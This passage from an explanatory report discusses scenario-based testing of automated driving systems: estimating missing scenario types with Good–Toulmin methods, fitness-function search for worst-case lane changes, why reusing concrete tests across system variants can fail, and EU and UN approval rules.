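At p_new = 0.001, going from 64 types to 128 raises the number of samples needed almost eightfold. This is consistent with the 2019 paper, although Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction. The 30-type city catalogue had already shown that S rises when some known types are rarer than p_new, and a finer catalogue has more such types. At p_new = 0.00001, the hypothetical type is again the rarest, and all three catalogues need about 300,000 samples, as the formula predicts.

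A single type may even account for the jump. The training data contained 9,841 scenarios, so a type with only one example has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and that type alone requires about 30,000 samples. By the same rule, 9,841 samples are enough in only one of the nine cases, the one with 64 types and p_new = 0.001.

These figures help compare catalogues, but they do not show how much traffic a developer must record. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right each made up about a third, whereas real motorway drivers mostly stay in their lane. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing type, so it would not detect a new one. The researchers want as few types as possible, to save data, without grouping dissimilar scenarios together, but they say there is still no reliable measure for finding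 that number.

### Estimating how many types are missing

Ries worked at a much finer level and asked how many new types further recording would reveal. The recordings came from a T-junction in a residential area of a southern German town. The program compared the paths of the ego vehicle and all relevant road users around it, and created a new cluster whenever a sequence resembled none of the existing ones. It produced 19,645 clusters, 74% of which contained a single sequence.

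To forecast the number of clusters, Ries used a method that Good and Toulmin developed in 1956 to estimate how many butterfly species remained undiscovered on an island. Let Φ₁ be the number of clusters with one sequence, Φ₂ the number with two, and so on. If the amount of data doubles, the expected number of new clusters is

Φ₁ − Φ₂ + Φ₃ − Φ₄ + …

Ries tested this on the first half of the data, which contained 11,688 clusters. The sum began 8,797 − 1,154 + 500 − 249 and came to 8,036, so the forecast for the full data was 19,724 clusters, 0.4% too high. A forecast from a quarter of the data to half was 6% too low. The method fails for forecasts beyond twice the original data, and Ries notes that it gives no confidence level. He therefore regards it as one of several supports for a safety argument.

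The same data can be used to check the Good–Turing estimate. After the first half, the estimated chance that the next sequence starts a new cluster is 8,797 / 52,852, or about 17%. In the second half, 15% of sequences started one, which is consistent with the estimate because the chance should fall slowly as the data grow. At the end of the month, the estimate was still about 14%. This catalogue would also have failed the Munich calculation. Some 14,500 clusters were seen only once, so the calculation would require well over a million sequences just to see all the known clusters again.

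A count of 19,645 scenario types seems too high for a quiet T-junction. Most of the single sequences involved many road users at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of road users. An ego vehicle and three other cars, each with six possible routes, can combine in 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. Many of these combinations may require the same behaviour from the ego vehicle. Ries suggests having experts review borderline cases and running early versions of the driving software in them to see whether the difference between two clusters matters for the system.

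## Can a recorded drive or a fixed test be reused for a new system?

A developer with a complete list of scenario types still has to choose a few concrete scenarios of each type. Reusing existing tests takes the least work. A company can re-run the tests from its last software version, replay recorded drives, or use a test catalogue, which is a fixed set of concrete scenarios meant for many systems. Pretschner's group argues that none of these approaches is sound in general, because a test that is good for one system can be useless for another.

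### What makes one test better than another?

The argument starts from Pretschner's chapter *Defect-based testing* (2017), which defines a good test case as one that reveals potential defects at a reasonable cost. In their 2021 article, Pretschner and colleagues explain that the defects need only be potential because a flawless system could have no good tests if only actual faults counted.

In ordinary software, for example, programmers often make mistakes at the ends of a range, so testers try the largest number a variable can hold, an empty list, or a calculation that might divide by zero. They are guessing where faults are likely, which lets them choose a few values from millions. Without such a guess, they might as well choose at random.

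Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues compared the faults that random testing, manual testers and users find, and concluded that each approach is good at uncovering different kinds. Pretschner and colleagues accept random tests as a supplement to systematic tests for safety-critical systems, but not as a replacement.

The group guesses that faults in driving systems show up near the limits of the safe operating envelope, so it looks for tests that push the system towards those limits.

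### Searching for the worst lane change

In *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019) turned this idea into formulas that a search algorithm can use. The algorithm starts with some concrete scenarios, which may be random. A simulator runs each one, and a fitness function scores the result, with lower scores being better. The algorithm then changes the values of the variables to lower the scores, and repeats the process until it runs out of time or the scores stop improving.

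The main template is

f = min (d(t) − safeDist(t)),

where d(t) is the distance to another car at time t, and safeDist(t) is the distance that the ego vehicle has to keep at that moment. The minimum is the margin at the most dangerous moment of the test. If it is negative, the ego vehicle came too close and failed. The distance alone would be misleading, because 15 metres may be plenty in slow traffic and far too little at 130 km/h.

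Many simulations never contain the manoeuvre that the tester wants to examine. The driving system controls when it pulls out, so the tester can't arrange the other cars correctly in advance. Hauer and colleagues therefore added templates for position and timing. The position template adds a penalty if, for example, the ego vehicle changes lanes ahead of a car that it should be behind. The timing template adds a penalty if two events that should coincide, such as two cars moving into the middle lane, happen too far apart. The penalty shrinks as the scenario gets closer to the desired form, which guides the algorithm's search.

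The templates are nested, with a large offset added to each penalty. Suppose the ego vehicle should change lanes behind another car, and the offset for changing lanes ahead of it is 1,000:

| What happens in the simulation | Score |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle stays in its lane | 10,000 |
| It changes lanes 80 metres ahead of the other car | 1,080 |
| It changes lanes 5 metres ahead of the other car | 1,005 |
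| It changes lanes behind the other car, with at least 12 metres to spare | 12 |
| It changes lanes behind the other car and comes 4 metres too close | −4 |

Without the offset, changing lanes 5 metres ahead would score 5 and beat the valid test, which has 12 metres to spare. The search would settle on a test of the wrong manoeuvre. Each offset must therefore be larger than any score at the next level down.

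Hauer and colleagues used the templates to write fitness functions for 24 types of motorway crash and near-crash, which other researchers had drawn from a large study of everyday driving. They worked through the most complex type in detail, with three other cars and ten variables. This shows that the templates can describe many dangerous situations, but it doesn't show that a search will find the worst case in each. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) later adapted the templates to intersection scenarios such as left turns.

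### Three variants of one planner

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, examined whether a good test stays good after a small change to the system. They chose an easy scenario, in which the ego vehicle changes lanes behind the only other car on the road. It had five variables:

- the speed of the ego vehicle (80 to 130 km/h)
- the speed of the other car (80 to 130 km/h)
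- the other car's starting position (0 to 500 metres)
- the other car's starting time (0 to 5 seconds)
- the delay before the ego vehicle receives the command to change lanes (0 to 5 seconds)

They tested three variants of one driving system in CarMaker, a commercial simulator. System A used a published planning method that predicts where nearby cars will be and keeps a time gap of 0.5 seconds from them, or about 14 metres at 100 km/h. System B kept 1.2 seconds, or about 33 metres. System C was B with weaker speed control, so the car followed its planned speed more gently. An engineer might make that change for passenger comfort.

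For each system, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best tests so far, ran 20 rounds of 20 simulations. Hauer and colleagues repeated these searches to rule out luck. They then took the best test for each system and ran it on the other two. The table shows how many metres each system had to spare, with negative numbers for violations of the safety distance:

| | System A | System B | System C |
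|---|---|---|---|
| Test found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Test found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Test found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

In its own test, System A stayed too close to the other car for about four seconds. It had adjusted quickly to its planned speed, so the fault was in the plan. But A passed the tests found for Systems B and C, with 2.6 and 20.2 metres to spare. A developer who relied on those two tests would have missed A's 14-metre violation.

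Each system did worst in its own test, as should happen with any search that works. The size of the differences is more informative, since the same system could fail one test badly and pass another easily, even though the three systems differed only in their settings.

System C's fault, however, showed up in all three tests. A team that built A, B and C in that order and kept its old tests would have caught it. The experiment therefore shows that reuse can fail, but not how often it does. Reuse failed when tests found for systems with a long time gap were used on one with a short gap. That could easily happen in practice, for example if a developer shortens the gap because the car hesitates too often.

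Hauer and colleagues expect reuse to work even less well between manufacturers, whose systems differ much more than these three do. In a more complex scenario, such as a lane change into a gap between two cars, another system might pull out at a different moment or not at all. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Why not replay recorded drives?

Industry, large research projects and certification bodies were discussing a proposal to select drives from a large collection of recordings and use them as tests for any system. In their 2021 article, Pretschner and colleagues reply that a good test for a VW Beetle is not automatically a good test for a Ferrari.

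Suppose a test shows that a lane-change assistant pulls in too close behind another car. The engineers make the assistant more cautious and run the same test again. Now the car stays in its lane, so the test no longer measures the distance it keeps during a lane change. If the gap were slightly larger, the assistant might still change lanes and come too close.

Selecting only the critical moments from the recordings does not solve the problem. Hauer and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that those moments were critical for the car that made the recording. Another car might have slowed down earlier and had no difficulty.

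Pretschner and colleagues consider the test no better than a random one, even though it checks that the assistant does not change lanes when it shouldn't. There are countless other situations in which the assistant should stay in its lane, and they see no reason to prefer this one. Neither a guess about likely faults nor an assessment of risk singles it out. There is usually no requirement that describes exactly this situation either, and in practice lane-change assistants have no explicit specification at all.

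This reply is stronger against reusing a recording from someone else's car than against reusing a test that once exposed a fault in the same product. Old faults sometimes come back, so a past fault is a reasonable guess about where to look. In the experiment, running A's test on System B showed that the longer time gap had removed the violation in that situation. If an engineer later changed the gap back to 0.5 seconds, the same test would reveal the fault in a single simulation. It would still be a poor measure of B's safety, because it left B 5.6 metres to spare, while the search had found a case with only 2.8.

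Hauer and colleagues do allow tests to be reused if the test engineer can give an independent reason to think they are still good, for instance that the car's driving behaviour has not changed. Pretschner and colleagues add that regression tests, which programmers re-run after a change, are normally meant for functions that the change did not affect. Showing that a function is unaffected is easier for a door lock than for a planner, where one new setting can affect almost every manoeuvre.

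Hauer and colleagues propose reusing the parameterised scenarios, which recorded drives can help to define, and searching for new concrete ones for each system. Each search in the experiment needed 400 simulations, whereas reusing an old test needs one, but they think the extra simulations are unavoidable unless someone can justify keeping the old tests.

### Comparing and approving vehicles

Fixed tests are useful for comparing systems because they give every system the same task. In *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024) call for openly available benchmarks, partly because few researchers have the resources to build their own. But fixed tests can mislead. In the 2020 results, System A looks much safer than System C on the tests found for B and C, although A's worst violation was more than three times as large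 as C's.

In the 2019 paper, Hauer and colleagues suggest comparing systems by how each performs in its own worst case. This is fairer if the searches for those cases are equally thorough, but a manufacturer that searches less thoroughly will tend to find milder worst cases and so get a better result. An approval authority would have to run the searches itself or set rules for them. Fixed tests avoid this problem, although developers can tune their systems to pass them. It seems sensible to use a small fixed set of tests for comparison and a new search for finding faults.

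The European Union's approval rules already contain some fixed elements. According to the EU, the rules set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging manufacturers' simulation results. According to a UK government summary, the tests must include "a minimum set of traffic scenarios". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026.

The United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two new regulations is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The other is a global technical regulation. *Proposal for a New United Nations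 Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says that countries such as the United States would have to adopt it into their own rules before it applied there.

According to *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the technical regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release. A session report on the same site cites a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

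Passing a fixed catalogue is therefore not enough under either the European or the UN rules. The European set is only a minimum. The UN rules seem to leave manufacturers more freedom to choose their tests, which makes the Munich argument more relevant. A manufacturer that relies on old tests should be able to explain why they still suit the new version.

Authorities can also standardise scenario types without fixing the concrete tests. The French transport directorate, DGITM (2025), has published a list of functional scenarios to help manufacturers identify what to consider. Reusing scenario types in this way is compatible with the Munich remedy.

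### What the search and the simulator can miss

Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that a heuristic search is not guaranteed to find the worst case. System B passed every test in its search, but Hauer and colleagues call it only "seemingly safe". The search's 400 simulations are few for five variables. Spread evenly, they would cover only about three values of each. A genetic algorithm does better than an even spread because it concentrates on promising areas, but it can still miss a small dangerous area elsewhere. The 2.8 metres is therefore the smallest margin the search found, and the true minimum could be lower or even negative.

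The search also cannot find dangers that the scenario leaves out. For example, none of the five variables made the other car brake suddenly. Hauer and colleagues left out sensing to make the results easier to interpret, and they replaced the decision to change lanes with a timer, so the results apply only to planning and control.

Even a complete search would find only the worst case in the simulator. Birchler and colleagues explain that simulators simplify the world to keep computing time manageable, and that motors and other actuators, sensor noise and delays, and reflections in camera images are particularly hard to simulate. One way to measure the error is to run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare the vehicle's paths.

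Small errors could matter for a system like B. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the largest that the speed ranges allow, real brakes that respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones would leave the ego vehicle 2.8 metres closer to the other car, which uses up B's entire margin. The search may make such errors more likely to matter, because it looks for extreme situations, where engineers have probably had less chance to compare the simulator with a real car.

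Regulators have recently paid more attention to this problem. A June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each of their simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes frameworks for assessing a simulation's credibility. These documents would require manufacturers to justify their simulations, but they do not show how accurate today's simulators are.

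Repeating a few of the worst simulated tests on a track would check the simulation directly. The 2020 experiment would need only three such tests, one for each system. If the distances on the track differed from the simulated ones by more than a few metres, the simulation could not support the claim that System B is safe.

Schallau, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, operate the system in its real environment instead of a simulator and record the data. They then identify scenarios in the recordings and check whether the system met its requirements. Because each recording shows the system's own behaviour, the method avoids the mismatch that Pretschner and colleagues criticise. But dangerous situations are rare on real roads, and a new software version that drives differently needs new recordings.
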